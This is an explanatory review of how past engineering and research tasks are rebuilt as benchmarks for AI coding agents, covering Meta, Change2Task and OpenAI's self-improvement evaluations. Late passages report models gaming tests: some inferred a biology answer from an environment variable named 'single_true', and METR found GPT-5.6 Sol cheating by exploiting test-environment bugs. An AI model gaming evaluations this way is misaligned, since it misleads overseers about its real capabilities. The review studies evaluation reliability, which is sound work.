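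A company can also save the software environment for each task soon after the engineer finishes it. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, build a container for each task and test it offline on the code from before and after the engineer's work. They use a language model to identify tools from the record of the developer's session that the project's files don't list, such as a database program already on the developer's machine. A simple check then rejects any suggested tool whose name doesn't appear in the record.

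These containers should not need renewal, although they may contain newer libraries than the developer had. But the researchers leave out any task that needs outside credentials or special hardware. This rule might exclude much of the work at Meta that depends on internal services.

Meta does not always back changes out. Shahidi and colleagues give the agent the code from just before the reference change, so at least some old commits are still usable at Meta. These tasks had no fail-to-pass tests, so a language model grades the agent's work by comparing it with the reference change. This avoids running old tests, but the grades are less reliable. Engineers who reviewed 58 of the verdicts judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all 5 wrong verdicts, the model had rejected a solution for lacking details that were not in the task description.

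The evidence from Jha and colleagues is therefore strongest about Meta. They know the company's tools, and their list of expiry periods credibly explains why old environments fail there. Their 132 tasks also show that backing out can produce a working benchmark in a very large monorepo. Other companies may keep compilers for longer or have better historical search, so the periods of 30 to 365 days are not a general rule.

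Outsiders can't rerun the tasks because the code is private. The paper also doesn't compare backed-out tasks with the same tasks in their original environments, so it can't show whether using today's code makes the tasks easier or harder. It isn't much help with old training runs on a GPU cluster either, since its tasks are code changes that ordinary tests can check.

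## A paired experiment: undoing old changes on current code

Meta's results don't show whether a backed-out task is as hard as the same task in its original environment. Qi and colleagues tested this in Change2Task (July 2026, revised in November). They took finished changes that already had a working historical version in public benchmarks, undid each change on the project's current code, and had the same four agents attempt both versions.

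### Three ways to undo a change

Git can express a merged change as a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. Change2Task tries up to three methods of undoing the change, moving to the next only when one fails.

Patch reversal applies the old patch backwards. It works only if the lines around the change have stayed much the same since.

Code mapping searches today's file for the code that the engineer added and swaps the earlier code back in. Suppose a fix replaced `read_index(path)` with `cached_index(path)`, and a colleague later moved that code into a loop. The line is now indented further, so the old patch no longer applies, but code mapping can ignore indentation to find it. Code mapping fails if the code appears in several places or nowhere, and it doesn't handle changes that only added or only deleted lines.

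In the last method, an agent (Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8) rewrites code that people have renamed, moved or split up since the original change. It gets the original request, the old patch and the relevant parts of today's code, and has to remove the effect of the old change while keeping everything that developers have added since. It may not edit tests or dependency lists. If its patch fails a check, it is told why and tries again, up to a total of four attempts. Meta's simpler system instead drops a change once it no longer reverts cleanly.

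One worked example is a change to Towncrier, a Python tool that assembles a project's release notes from many small files. The original pull request let users choose which section of the notes a new file belongs to, and it changed 160 lines in four files. The same command has since gained other options, and developers have reorganised the code that decides where to save each file. Checking out the old commit would lose all of that. The agent instead removed only the code that selects and validates sections, in a patch of 121 lines in two files. Change2Task then compared three states of the code:

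| State | 4 target tests | 16 regression tests |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy: today's code | Pass | Pass |
| Task: section choice removed | Fail | Pass |
| Restored: section choice put back | Pass | Pass |

The target tests are the fail-to-pass tests, and the regression tests are the pass-to-pass tests. Running both on the healthy code excludes tests that are already broken. In the task state, the target tests must fail because the feature is gone, while the regression tests show whether the removal damaged anything else. If both sets pass in the restored state, a solution exists. This check is weak when the restoring patch exactly reverses the removal, because the restored code is identical to the healthy code and only an unreliable test could fail.

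### Most changes needed the agent

Qi and colleagues began with 1,783 records of past changes. They kept 1,130 that had a clear purpose and usable tests, and whose behaviour still existed in a current version that runs. Change2Task turned 900 of these (79.6%) into finished tasks. Patch reversal produced 95 of the 900, code mapping 190 and the agent 615 (68.3%). The success rate varied little by type of work. It was lowest for moving code to a new programming interface (76.3%) and highest for adding features (82.0%).

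In a sample of 500 changes, 100 of each type, patch reversal and code mapping together recovered 125. The agent's first attempt raised the total to 330, and its later attempts, made with feedback, added another 65, for a total of 395.

The success rate may also depend on the model. On a separate set of 200 changes that needed an agent, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 24 to 28 in a single attempt and GPT-5.6 Terra on 14 to 18. In the sample of 500, Opus succeeded at its first attempt on 205 of the 375 changes that reached it, though the 200 changes may have been harder.

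An earlier method, PR Mirror, also uses a language model to undo pull requests on current code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) developed it in *SWE-smith* to produce training tasks for coding agents. The model receives the old patch and rewrites each affected file to remove the change. Yang and colleagues kept the result if it broke at least one previously passing test. This happened in 33.8% of attempts and produced 2,344 tasks, at about 5.5 cents per attempt. Many of the other attempts failed because no test covered the change.

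Qi and colleagues ran both methods on the same 621 bug fixes:

| Method | Bug fixes recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reversal of the patch | 81 | 13.0% |
| PR Mirror | 387 | 62.3% |
| Change2Task | 500 | 80.5% |

PR Mirror did much better here than in its developers' own work, probably because the 621 fixes had already passed several filters and the model was newer. Both methods used Opus 4.8 with the same budget and up to four candidate patches. But only Change2Task could use code mapping and feedback from failed checks, while PR Mirror wrote each candidate without knowing what was wrong with the previous one. The 113 additional fixes are therefore good evidence that those two features help.

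### Equal averages and matching results

For the paired test, four agents each attempted all 900 tasks in both versions. The original version was the official benchmark task on the old code, and the reconstructed version was the current code with the change undone. For each pair, the agent had the same model, tools, information about the task and 30-minute limit. This produced 3,600 pairs of results:

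| | Solved the reconstructed task | Failed the reconstructed task |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved the original task** | 1,292 | 186 |
| **Failed the original task** | 186 | 1,936 |

The agents solved 1,478 tasks in each version, or 41.1%. The equal totals alone are weak evidence that the tasks are equivalent, because the agents could solve 41.1% of each version without solving any task in both. But they solved both versions in 1,292 cases and neither in 1,936, so their results matched in 3,228 cases, or 89.7%.

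Some of this agreement would occur by luck. If the results on the two versions were unrelated, an agent would solve both with probability 0.411 × 0.411 and fail both with probability 0.589 × 0.589:

chance agreement = 0.411² + 0.589² ≈ 0.52

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of how far agreement exceeds chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

kappa = (0.897 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.79

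The agents differ somewhat:

| Agent and model | Original tasks solved | Reconstructed tasks solved | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 401 | 397 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 437 | 449 | 86.9% | 0.74 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 186 | 168 | 95.3% | 0.85 |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-5.6 Terra | 454 | 464 | 86.4% | 0.73 |

Gemini has the highest agreement partly because it failed most tasks in both versions. Its chance agreement is 68%, compared with 50% for Copilot.

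Qi and colleagues give a 95% interval of −1.1 to +1.1 percentage points for the difference between the two overall solve rates. They calculated it as if the 3,600 pairs were independent, but each of the 900 tasks appears four times, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Still, the average difference in difficulty between the two versions of these tasks is probably not large.

### How often an agent disagrees with itself

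The results differed between versions in 10.3% of pairs. Undoing the change on newer code may have caused some of these differences, but an agent can also solve a task on one run and fail the same task on the next. To separate these causes, a tester needs to know how often an agent's results differ between runs on the same version.

The paper doesn't give that number. Each agent made one scored attempt at each version in the main test, and Qi and colleagues use the repeated runs they report to compare the original version with the reconstructed one, not to compare two runs on the same version.

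*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents on web development, gives a rough idea of how often results change between identical experiments. Its simulated user gives feedback only after an agent's first attempt fails, so first attempts are the same experiment with or without the simulated user. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one setting and failed in the other. With another model, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did.

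Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which also supplied some of the tasks for Change2Task. They estimate that the model Devstral-2, with a simple harness, would solve 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five runs but only 49.1% in all five. It would solve 27.1% of the tasks in some of the five runs but not others.

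That figure can be converted into a rate of disagreement between two runs. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and five runs give mixed results with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. For any p, the first probability is between 0.40 and 0.53 times the second, so two runs of Devstral-2 would disagree on about 11% to 14% of tasks.

By this measure, the 10.3% in the paired test is no more than one would expect from running the same tasks twice. But the measure comes from different agents, and the ones that Qi and colleagues tested may be more consistent. If those agents' results changed between identical runs on 10% of tasks, reconstruction would have added almost nothing, whereas at 5% it would account for roughly half of the differences. Running each agent twice on the original tasks would show how much reconstruction contributed.

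### Flips that cancel out

The overall difference is exactly zero partly because the agents' gains and losses happened to cancel out. On the reconstructed tasks, Claude Code gained 12 and Copilot gained 10, while Codex lost 4 and Gemini lost 18.

Most of these shifts are small enough to be chance, but Gemini's may not be. It solved 30 tasks only in the original version and 12 only in the reconstructed one. If each of those 42 differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time. Under the same assumption, the probability that at least one of the four agents would show such a split is about 3%. This is a reason to suspect that the newer code made some tasks harder for Gemini, a possible effect that the overall average does not show.

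The differences also cancel out within types of work. On tasks that involved moving to a new programming interface, Codex did five points worse on the reconstructed version and Copilot did five points better. Each figure comes from 100 tasks, so neither is reliable, and the test could easily miss a real effect on one type of work.

Memorization could also make the two versions look more alike than they are, because a model that remembers a fix may solve both even if one would otherwise be harder. Of the 500 bug fixes, 270 come from SWE-bench or its subsets, and OpenAI found that some models could reproduce fixes for those tasks. The reconstructed version has an extra weakness because its solution is in the project's current public code, which a model may have read in training.

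### Tasks that current code no longer allows

The paired test covers only tasks that Change2Task could reconstruct, so it leaves out those that later development changed most. Of the original 1,783 records, 288 dropped out because no current version of the project would run. Later filters required the old behaviour to still exist in the current code. Another 230 changes passed these filters, but Change2Task could not turn them into acceptable tasks.

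Qi and colleagues got 195 of those 230 running in their old form with RepoLaunch, a tool that prepares old revisions, which raised the total to 1,095 of 1,130 (96.9%). This is a good argument for a company to use both methods. The success rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, though, because the 900 finished tasks all come from existing benchmarks, whose developers had already found ways to run the old versions.

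Security researchers have seen the same thing happen to old bugs. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark for fuzzers (the crash-finding programs that OSS-Fuzz runs), reintroduced 118 real bugs into newer versions of the software by reverting the fixes. *In the Magma chamber* (2025), by another team, tested how well this method works as the software changes, using 32 of the vulnerabilities that can be triggered with a public input.

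Reversing the patches automatically with Git failed on the latest version of every project. When the researchers restored the old lines by hand, the input still triggered 24 of the 32 faults in an earlier version of the software, but only 17 in the latest. They revived nine more by also undoing later changes, and gave up on the other six. The work took more than a year and was done in 2025 or earlier, without a coding agent.

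About half of the later changes that kept old faults from reappearing were new checks on the program's input. One old fault in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, reappeared only after the researchers also removed a later check for the end of the input. Two faults in the image library libTIFF became unreachable when its maintainers deleted the small tools that the known inputs relied on.

Undoing more of the later work can break other parts of the program. Reviving one fault in the programming language Lua made most of the language's own tests fail. Change2Task would reject such a task because it requires the regression tests to pass in every state. Checking for the pass, fail, pass sequence also identifies cases where the old problem can no longer occur, as with the slow loader.

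Neither check catches a problem that has become easier to solve. Suppose an engineer once had to write a caching function from scratch, and the project now has a general one that other code also uses. Removing the old fix leaves that function in place, so an agent can repair the loader with a single call to it. The target tests still behave correctly in all three states, even though the agent no longer has to do most of the original work.

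Qi and colleagues look for such changes in two ways. One is a score that compares the historical patch with the patch that restores today's code, in both size and shape. A score of 1 means they match, and the average is 0.894. Tests make up 24% of the score and match perfectly in every finished task, so the average for the code alone is about 0.86. Security repairs differ most. In a typical pair, the shorter patch has about two-thirds as many changed lines as the longer one.

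However, patch size is only a rough guide to difficulty. A one-line fix can take days to find, and a long patch may repeat one simple edit.

The other check was whether the tasks in each pair had the same purpose. Two language models compared the trigger, expected behaviour and tests of 912 pairs, without information about how Change2Task had made them. Both accepted 834. The researchers reviewed the remaining 78 by hand and excluded 12, for example because the modern task had a different trigger or no longer covered an important boundary case. This is useful evidence that the paired tasks have the same purpose, but tasks with the same purpose can take very different amounts of work.

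### Savings from sharing an environment

Testers can undo several changes on the same version of a project, each in its own copy, and prepare the environment only once. Qi and colleagues needed 388 environments for their 900 tasks, and compared the cost with preparing one for every task:

| | Separate environments | Shared environments | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup time | 3,240 hours | 1,349 hours | 58.4% |
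| Storage | 5,580 GB | 1,607 GB | 71.2% |
| Total cost | $1,917 | $1,710 | 10.8% |

The total cost fell much less because sharing doesn't reduce the work of creating and testing 900 separate tasks, and the extra automation and the rewriting agent add expenses. The net saving was $207, or 23 cents per task.

Savings also depend on how many tasks can share one version. Bug fixes benefited most, while tasks about new programming interfaces benefited less because each needed its own environment.

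The separate environments in this comparison also used current code. The figures therefore measure the benefit of sharing, but not the resources needed to restore 900 old environments, many of which might fail to build. Testers can also share old environments, as Badertdinov and colleagues did for tasks from the same minor version of a project.

Sharing an environment saves far more storage when one version of the code supports hundreds of tasks. Yang and colleagues made about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, with one environment per repository, and needed 295 gigabytes. They estimate that a separate image for each task would take 50 to 150 terabytes. Most of their tasks contain artificial bugs, which a tester can add to any version of the code, whereas a company rerunning its own past work is limited to tasks its engineers have already done.

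### A thousand tasks from private code

Qi and colleagues also used Change2Task to produce 1,000 tasks from 11 private industrial repositories. The strongest model solved 14.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts (Pass@3). On a fixed set of 500 private tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15.8% at least once, Grok 4.6 solved 12.4%, and two smaller models solved less than 3%.

These scores are far below the 41.1% on public tasks, where each agent had only one attempt. Private code probably explains part of the gap, since no model has seen the fixes and the projects may depend on knowledge that isn't written in the code. The type of work matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16 of 24 tasks that asked for new tests but only 26 of 236 that asked for new features, and features make up nearly half of the 1,000 tasks. Also, 43.6% of the tasks come from a single repository.

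Reconstruction might also have made some tasks harder. Qi and colleagues report no historical versions of the private tasks, so nobody can compare an agent's results on the current and old code. The 1,000 tasks show that Change2Task can run on company code, but they don't test how faithfully it reconstructs tasks there.

A paired test on this code would need many tasks. If an agent solves only 14.6% of tasks in each version, unrelated results would agree about 75% of the time (0.146² + 0.854²), because the agent fails both versions of most tasks. Agreement of 90%, close to the figure for the public tasks, would then give a kappa of only about 0.60.

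## What OpenAI and other AI developers disclose about their own past tasks

The paired experiment used ordinary software changes. For tasks closer to frontier AI research, much of the public evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its new models. They describe four tests built from OpenAI's own past work:

| Test | What OpenAI restores or saves | What the agent has to do |
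|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | A repository from before a pull request | Make the change that the prompt describes |
| Monorepo-Bench | A large internal repository from before a change | Make the change that the prompt describes |
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | Material from research experiments, which OpenAI doesn't describe in detail | Find and resolve a bug |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Old code, logs and experiment data | Explain what went wrong |

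The first two are mostly software engineering, though the code belongs to an AI developer. The other two test the diagnosis of research problems.

### Old branches and hidden tests

In December 2025, OpenAI said that it took the tasks for OpenAI PRs directly from its employees' pull requests. The agent edits the old code with command-line tools and Python, and succeeds only if every test for the task passes.

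People write the prompts and tests by hand. This takes staff time, but the writers can avoid tests that rely on a service that no longer exists or on a function name that isn't in the prompt. They also write hints, but OpenAI doesn't explain what the hints contain or when the agent gets them. A hint that includes the name of the right file could save the agent most of the search.

Grading with unit tests keeps the environment small, because a unit test checks one piece of code and usually runs on a single machine. The tester needs the old code and its libraries but rarely a cluster. The slow loader could be graded this way, since a unit test can count how often it reads the index. But a prompt that describes the required change would reveal why the loader is slow.

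By March 2026, Monorepo-Bench had replaced OpenAI PRs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes almost the same procedure, but the tasks are now "pull-request style" contributions, so it is unclear whether every task is a change that an employee actually made.

OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench in July because it was becoming saturated, with scores so close to the maximum that it could hardly separate good models from better ones. The high scores are indirect evidence that most of the restored environments worked, because an agent normally can't pass the hidden tests in a broken one.

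### Forty-one bugs from research experiments

The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but need no new infrastructure, so OpenAI expects progress on them to be an early sign of broader research progress. This probably also makes old bugs easier to restore than most research work, because much of the evidence is already in files.

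The test also includes six tasks on alignment auditing, the search for unwanted behaviour in a model or faults in how it was trained. The agent has to rediscover problems that OpenAI's researchers found in real experiments, without being told what to look for. This keeps more of the original job than a prompt describing the required change would. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether these six tasks are among the 41.

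In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest median score, 50.5%, but was not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also very roughly estimated how long each bug would have taken an experienced researcher, and found that GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs with longer estimates.

In that analysis, an answer passed if it gave any help that would unblock the user, including a partial explanation. With the slow loader, an agent might pass by saying that the GPUs are waiting for data and that the researcher should look at the loader, without finding the index or the change in the storage package. Such a pass is weaker evidence than a fix that passes hidden tests.

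Scores have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.5 for two new models, Sol and Terra. In September, OpenAI reported 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, still below the score it treats as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement, which earlier cards define as equal to a strong mid-career research engineer. Two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, did slightly worse than their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

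The April and September figures may not measure quite the same thing. Astra's score equals 32 of the 41 bugs solved (32/41 = 0.7805). But 50.5% of 41 is 20.7 bugs, so the median score in April must come from some other calculation, perhaps with partial credit or several runs. The apparent gain of 28 points is therefore only a rough estimate. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence, because OpenAI compared the two models in the same card.

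The test is also small, with only 41 bugs. If these were a random sample of similar bugs, the 95% margin of error on Astra's score would be about 13 percentage points either way.

### Problems that held up a project for a day

OpenAI-Proof Q&A has 20 problems, each of which delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. The problems include unexpected slowdowns, strange measurements during training and subtle bugs. The slow loader would fit well if it had taken a team more than a day to solve.

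The agent gets a container with access to the code and the run artifacts, which are the files that a training run produces. It has to explain the cause of each problem. OpenAI reports the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt.

Scores were very low. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a best result of 8.33%, from GPT-5.2-Codex. In April, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three models compared, with 5.8%. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so these scores equal about 1.7 and 1.2 problems. OpenAI probably averaged several attempts, since neither is a whole number. The lower April figure doesn't indicate a decline, because the difference is only half a problem and the two cards seem to compare different models.

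In the GPT-5.5 card, the best debugging score is almost nine times the best score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Part of the reason is surely that OpenAI chose the 20 Q&A problems because they had delayed a whole team. Differences in grading and in what the agent could see may also contribute.

### Why OpenAI asks for a diagnosis

If a model diagnoses a problem from saved records, nobody has to rebuild the cluster. Suppose each of the 20 problems needed 384 GPUs for five hours, about the scale of the Hugging Face case. One attempt would take 1,920 GPU-hours, and three attempts at all 20 problems would take 115,200. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, OpenAI would pay about $230,000 to test each model. Storing logs costs very little by comparison, and every model is given the same evidence.

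OpenAI-Proof Q&A clearly works this way. The debugging test seems to as well, since OpenAI attributes Astra's better score to searching large codebases, inspecting experiments and identifying likely causes. OpenAI mentions no cluster for either test, but the agents may still have had one.

The disadvantage is that the agent may be unable to run the next experiment. The Hugging Face team got an important clue by shortening the planned run. An agent with only the earlier logs could suspect the data loader after reading its code, but it couldn't test this by shortening the run. It might still be able to run a small piece of the code in its container, which would be enough for some bugs.

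The tester also has to choose where the saved records stop. If they include the shortened run, the agent gets the clue without having to think of the experiment, but if they end on the day the team first noticed the problem, the agent may not have enough evidence to find the cause. OpenAI doesn't disclose which cutoff it used.

### Problems that no agent could solve

In July, OpenAI stopped using OpenAI-Proof Q&A after a review found that some problems "were not solvable under test conditions". OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were unsolvable or why. A decisive log may have been missing, the answer may have depended on an experiment that the agent couldn't run, or the expected answer may have included something that only the original team knew.

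OpenAI's teams had solved all 20 problems, so a finished task can become impossible when somebody restores only part of its environment.

The unsolvable problems probably don't explain most of the failures. If half of the 20 were unsolvable, a model that scored 5.8% overall would have solved about 12% of the rest. The models would have done well on the solvable problems only if nearly all of the 20 were unsolvable.

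The mistake still matters for safety because an impossible problem makes a model look less capable than it is. In December and March, OpenAI relied partly on its self-improvement tests, including this one, to rule out High capability. In March, it described its results as a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or a different harness could bring out more ability. A faulty environment is another reason to treat a low score as a lower bound.

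High scores are easier to interpret. If Astra solved 32 of the research bugs without seeing leaked answers, and none of its solutions were wrongly marked as correct, then at least those 32 can be solved under the test conditions. The other nine may be difficult or impossible.

The tester could help tell which by giving one of the nine bugs to a researcher who had never seen it, in the same container and with the same records. OpenAI had 12 experts with PhDs attempt the questions in a laboratory biology test. It doesn't report a similar trial for the research bugs, only how long the original solutions took.

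### New tasks in place of old ones

OpenAI revised its whole set of self-improvement tests in July, to include more realistic, end-to-end tasks that newer models can attempt. Of the five tests in the new set, only the debugging evaluation uses OpenAI's own finished work:

- KernelGen 1P asks the agent to write fast kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic, for OpenAI's own hardware.
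- NanoGPT asks it to speed up the training of a small language model.
- PostTrainBench Lite asks it to improve an existing open model.
- MLE-Bench Revised uses 72 problems based on public machine-learning competitions.

The agent in these tests can run experiments. In NanoGPT, it has one H100 GPU, and its score is the share of the baseline training time that it saves:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

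If the baseline takes ten minutes and the agent's version takes four, the score is 60%. A slower version scores zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so OpenAI knows that a score at least that high is possible. It had no such reference point for OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

These tests avoid the restoration problem because OpenAI sets up an environment specifically for them. But they don't measure whether a model could have done what OpenAI's researchers did last year. They are also much smaller than the real work. OpenAI notes that doing well on NanoGPT doesn't show that a model can design and operate frontier-scale training runs.

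EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement in November and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess High capability from those that are only informational. The rating is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, so it can't be converted into a score on past research bugs.

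### Details that OpenAI leaves out

The system cards for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe the past-task tests only briefly. Their sections on self-improvement leave out several details that OpenAI or other developers have given elsewhere:

| Missing detail | Why it matters | A comparable disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the snapshots | Older tasks may need more substitutes | Google gave the dates of the fixes for its 178 old bugs |
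| Internal tools | The original engineers may have relied on code search or dashboards | Google limited code search to results from before each fix |
| Computing power | It determines which experiments the agent can run | OpenAI allows one H100 GPU in NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite |
| Network access | The agent might need a live service, or might find the answer online | OpenAI allows internet access in PostTrainBench Lite, and Anthropic has suspended live access in all its internal evaluations |
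| Tasks dropped because nobody could restore them | The remaining tasks may not be typical | Meta filtered tens of thousands of changes down to 132 tasks and explained the steps |

These details are unknown, so the agents may have had internal tools, GPUs or network access. The December card discusses network access only for customers who use Codex. In the cloud version, the agent has no network access unless the user allows it. OpenAI doesn't state whether the same rule applied to OpenAI PRs.

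Google and Meta disclose more about their environments, partly because they were writing benchmark papers rather than safety reports on a new model. But their tasks are software engineering tasks, so readers can't learn from them how OpenAI restored a failed research experiment.

The cards also give little information about leakage in these tests. For example, OpenAI doesn't state whether it removed later branches from the old repositories.

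In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to judge which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the model wasn't supposed to know how many would. Some interim versions worked it out because the name of an environment variable (a setting on the test machine) included "single_true". OpenAI found this in the transcripts and retired the test, partly for that reason. An old research container could easily hold similar small clues.

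METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks. According to OpenAI's summary, METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating, which includes exploiting bugs in the test environment, and didn't consider the result a robust measure of the model's abilities. OpenAI gives no cheating rate for the 41 research bugs.

The meaning of a score could depend heavily on how many tasks were dropped. For its simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks, OpenAI disclosed that it had kept only work whose conversation and workspace it could recover. It gives no similar account of how it chose the 41 bugs, of which Astra solved 32, or 78%. If OpenAI had started with 60 bugs and left out 19 because they needed a cluster, Astra's score on all 60 could be anywhere from 53%, if it failed all 19, to 85%, if it solved them all.

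## How missing or altered parts change a task's difficulty

A score can mislead even when no task has been left out, because a restored task may be harder or easier than the original. It may even have become a different task. Changes to the slow loader's environment could have any of these effects:

| Change to the environment | Consequence for the slow loader | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No code search | The agent has to hunt for the code that calls the loader | Harder |
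| No colleague to ask | Nobody mentions the change in the storage package | Harder |
| No way to run the loader | The agent can't test a suspicion or a fix | Harder |
| Old packages already installed | The agent skips setup work that the researcher may have done | Easier |
| Only the loader's own logs | The agent doesn't have to rule out the GPUs or the network | Easier |
| One machine instead of a cluster | Fewer parts could be at fault | Usually easier |
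| Today's code, with a general caching function | One call can replace the twelve lines | Easier |
| An imitated scheduler that wrongly rejects long jobs | The agent investigates the rejections | A different task |

Researchers have tested some of these changes in controlled experiments, nearly all of them using public software tasks. The effects depend heavily on the agent and the type of task.

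### Losing a tool

In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of what happens when code search is missing. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python with and without two search tools, and changed nothing else. One tool finds code by meaning or keyword, and the other shows which functions call each other. Without the tools, the share of tasks solved fell from 50.4% to 41.9%. The share of attempts in which the first five files the agent turned to included at least one that needed changing fell from 84.5% to 44.3%.

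A different harness, designed around ordinary text search, solved 45.3% of the tasks with the same model. The difference between its score and that of the harness with the search tools could be due to chance. An agent designed to work without a code index may therefore perform nearly as well when a restored environment lacks one.

A missing tool doesn't always make a task harder. In *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 200 SWE-bench tasks with and without the ability to run the project's tests. In the restricted version, the prompt prohibited running tests, and the project's dependencies weren't installed. For Claude Code and Codex, this lowered the solve rate by only 1.25 points, a difference well within what chance could produce. Claude Code also used 56% less text and took about half the time.

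Lin and colleagues found two likely reasons. The agents almost always edited the right file even without running anything. When they could run tests but still failed the task, their solution had usually passed the tests they chose, so those tests didn't reveal the mistake.

Memorized fixes could also explain the result. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with an older open model, which solved 10% of the tasks either way. They point out that its training ended before SWE-bench Verified came out, but the bugs and their fixes were public well before then, so the training date is weak evidence against memorization.

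The result probably doesn't apply to the slow loader either. A SWE-bench task comes with a written report of the bug, and an agent can often find the fault by reading the code. The loader's code looks reasonable, and the fault becomes clear only when somebody measures how often the loader reads the index.

Missing documentation and missing colleagues are harder to study. The closest evidence is in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a public benchmark of longer tasks that adds a list of requirements and the expected interface to each problem description. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did significantly worse without these notes. *SWE-Bench Pro* attributes the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions and so reject valid code from an agent that had to guess. The original engineer could have learned the expected names from a reviewer. The lower scores therefore reflect missing information,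 but they don't show that the programming became harder.

### Meta's comparison of two harnesses

Meta's experience suggests that tools and written knowledge can partly replace each other. Jha and colleagues tested agents on their Harvest tasks with a basic and an advanced harness. The advanced harness had about three times as many tools, including ones for code navigation, error checking, formatting and searching internal knowledge, and agents consistently solved more tasks with it. File searches made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.6's tool calls in the basic harness and 13% in the advanced one.

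They also tested context files, in which Meta's developers describe a project's conventions, build details and common patterns. With the basic harness, the files raised the solve rate by 6.4 points. The agent used specialised tools it otherwise ignored, such as test runners for particular parts of the code, and fewer sessions ran out of steps (four instead of seven), but attempts took about 32% longer. With the advanced harness, the files didn't help and sometimes did slight harm, because its tools already provided much of the same information.

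This comparison is only partly about missing infrastructure. Code navigation and knowledge search depend on services that Meta runs, and a tester may be unable to restore those services to their state on a past date. An agent without them would work under roughly the same conditions as one using the basic harness. The context files also matter because a restored environment may lack the knowledge they contain.

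The other differences are in harness design. A tester can put the same formatting tool, planning list and prompts into any environment, old or new. The advanced harness changed all these things together, so its lead doesn't measure how much harder a task becomes when any one service is lost. Both harnesses also ran on current code with working services, so neither was tested with parts missing.

The 6.4 points equal about eight of the 132 tasks, and some of that difference could be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, an agent's score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

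Harness design can affect results much more than the context files did. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on the same 350 tasks in the same containers. With Qwen 3.6-flash as the model, the solve rate was 24.3 percentage points higher with the best harness than with the worst.

Sometimes the harness, the software between the model and its tools, is faulty. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports an initial score of 42% on SWE-bench Verified for gpt-oss-120b, an open model for which OpenAI had published a score of 62%. The harness was garbling some tool calls, and making it retry them raised the score to 64.6%. A company testing an agent on its own old tasks would have no published score to compare with.

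### Time limits and crowded machines

The same researchers measured how resource limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks such as compiling an old game or training a text classifier. Removing the limits on memory and on the agent's time raised scores by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks where the agent repeatedly ran out of time under the limits but reliably succeeded without them. Because the researchers lifted both limits together, the result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

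An agent loses part of its time to delays unrelated to its ability. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, slow responses from the model's server and slow downloads, when several tasks shared one machine's network connection, used up the time limit. If an agent has an hour and the old packages take 25 minutes to download, it has only 35 minutes to work. The tester can keep the download from using up the agent's time by starting the clock after setup.

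Tasks about speed are especially sensitive to other programs on the machine. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) rescored unchanged solutions that agents had already written for AlgoTune, a benchmark on making algorithms faster. When each task had its full share of processors and memory to itself, the second scoring differed from the first by 1% on average (standard deviation 5%). When the machine accepted more tasks than it could fully serve at once, scores rose by 77% on average (standard deviation 278%).

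Scores moved both up and down when other programs were running on the same machine. Suppose a score is the old code's running time divided by the new code's. If the old code takes 10 seconds and the new code takes 5, the score is 2. If another program slows the machine while the old code is running, the old time might rise to 20 seconds and the score to 4. A slowdown while the new code is running would lower the score instead.

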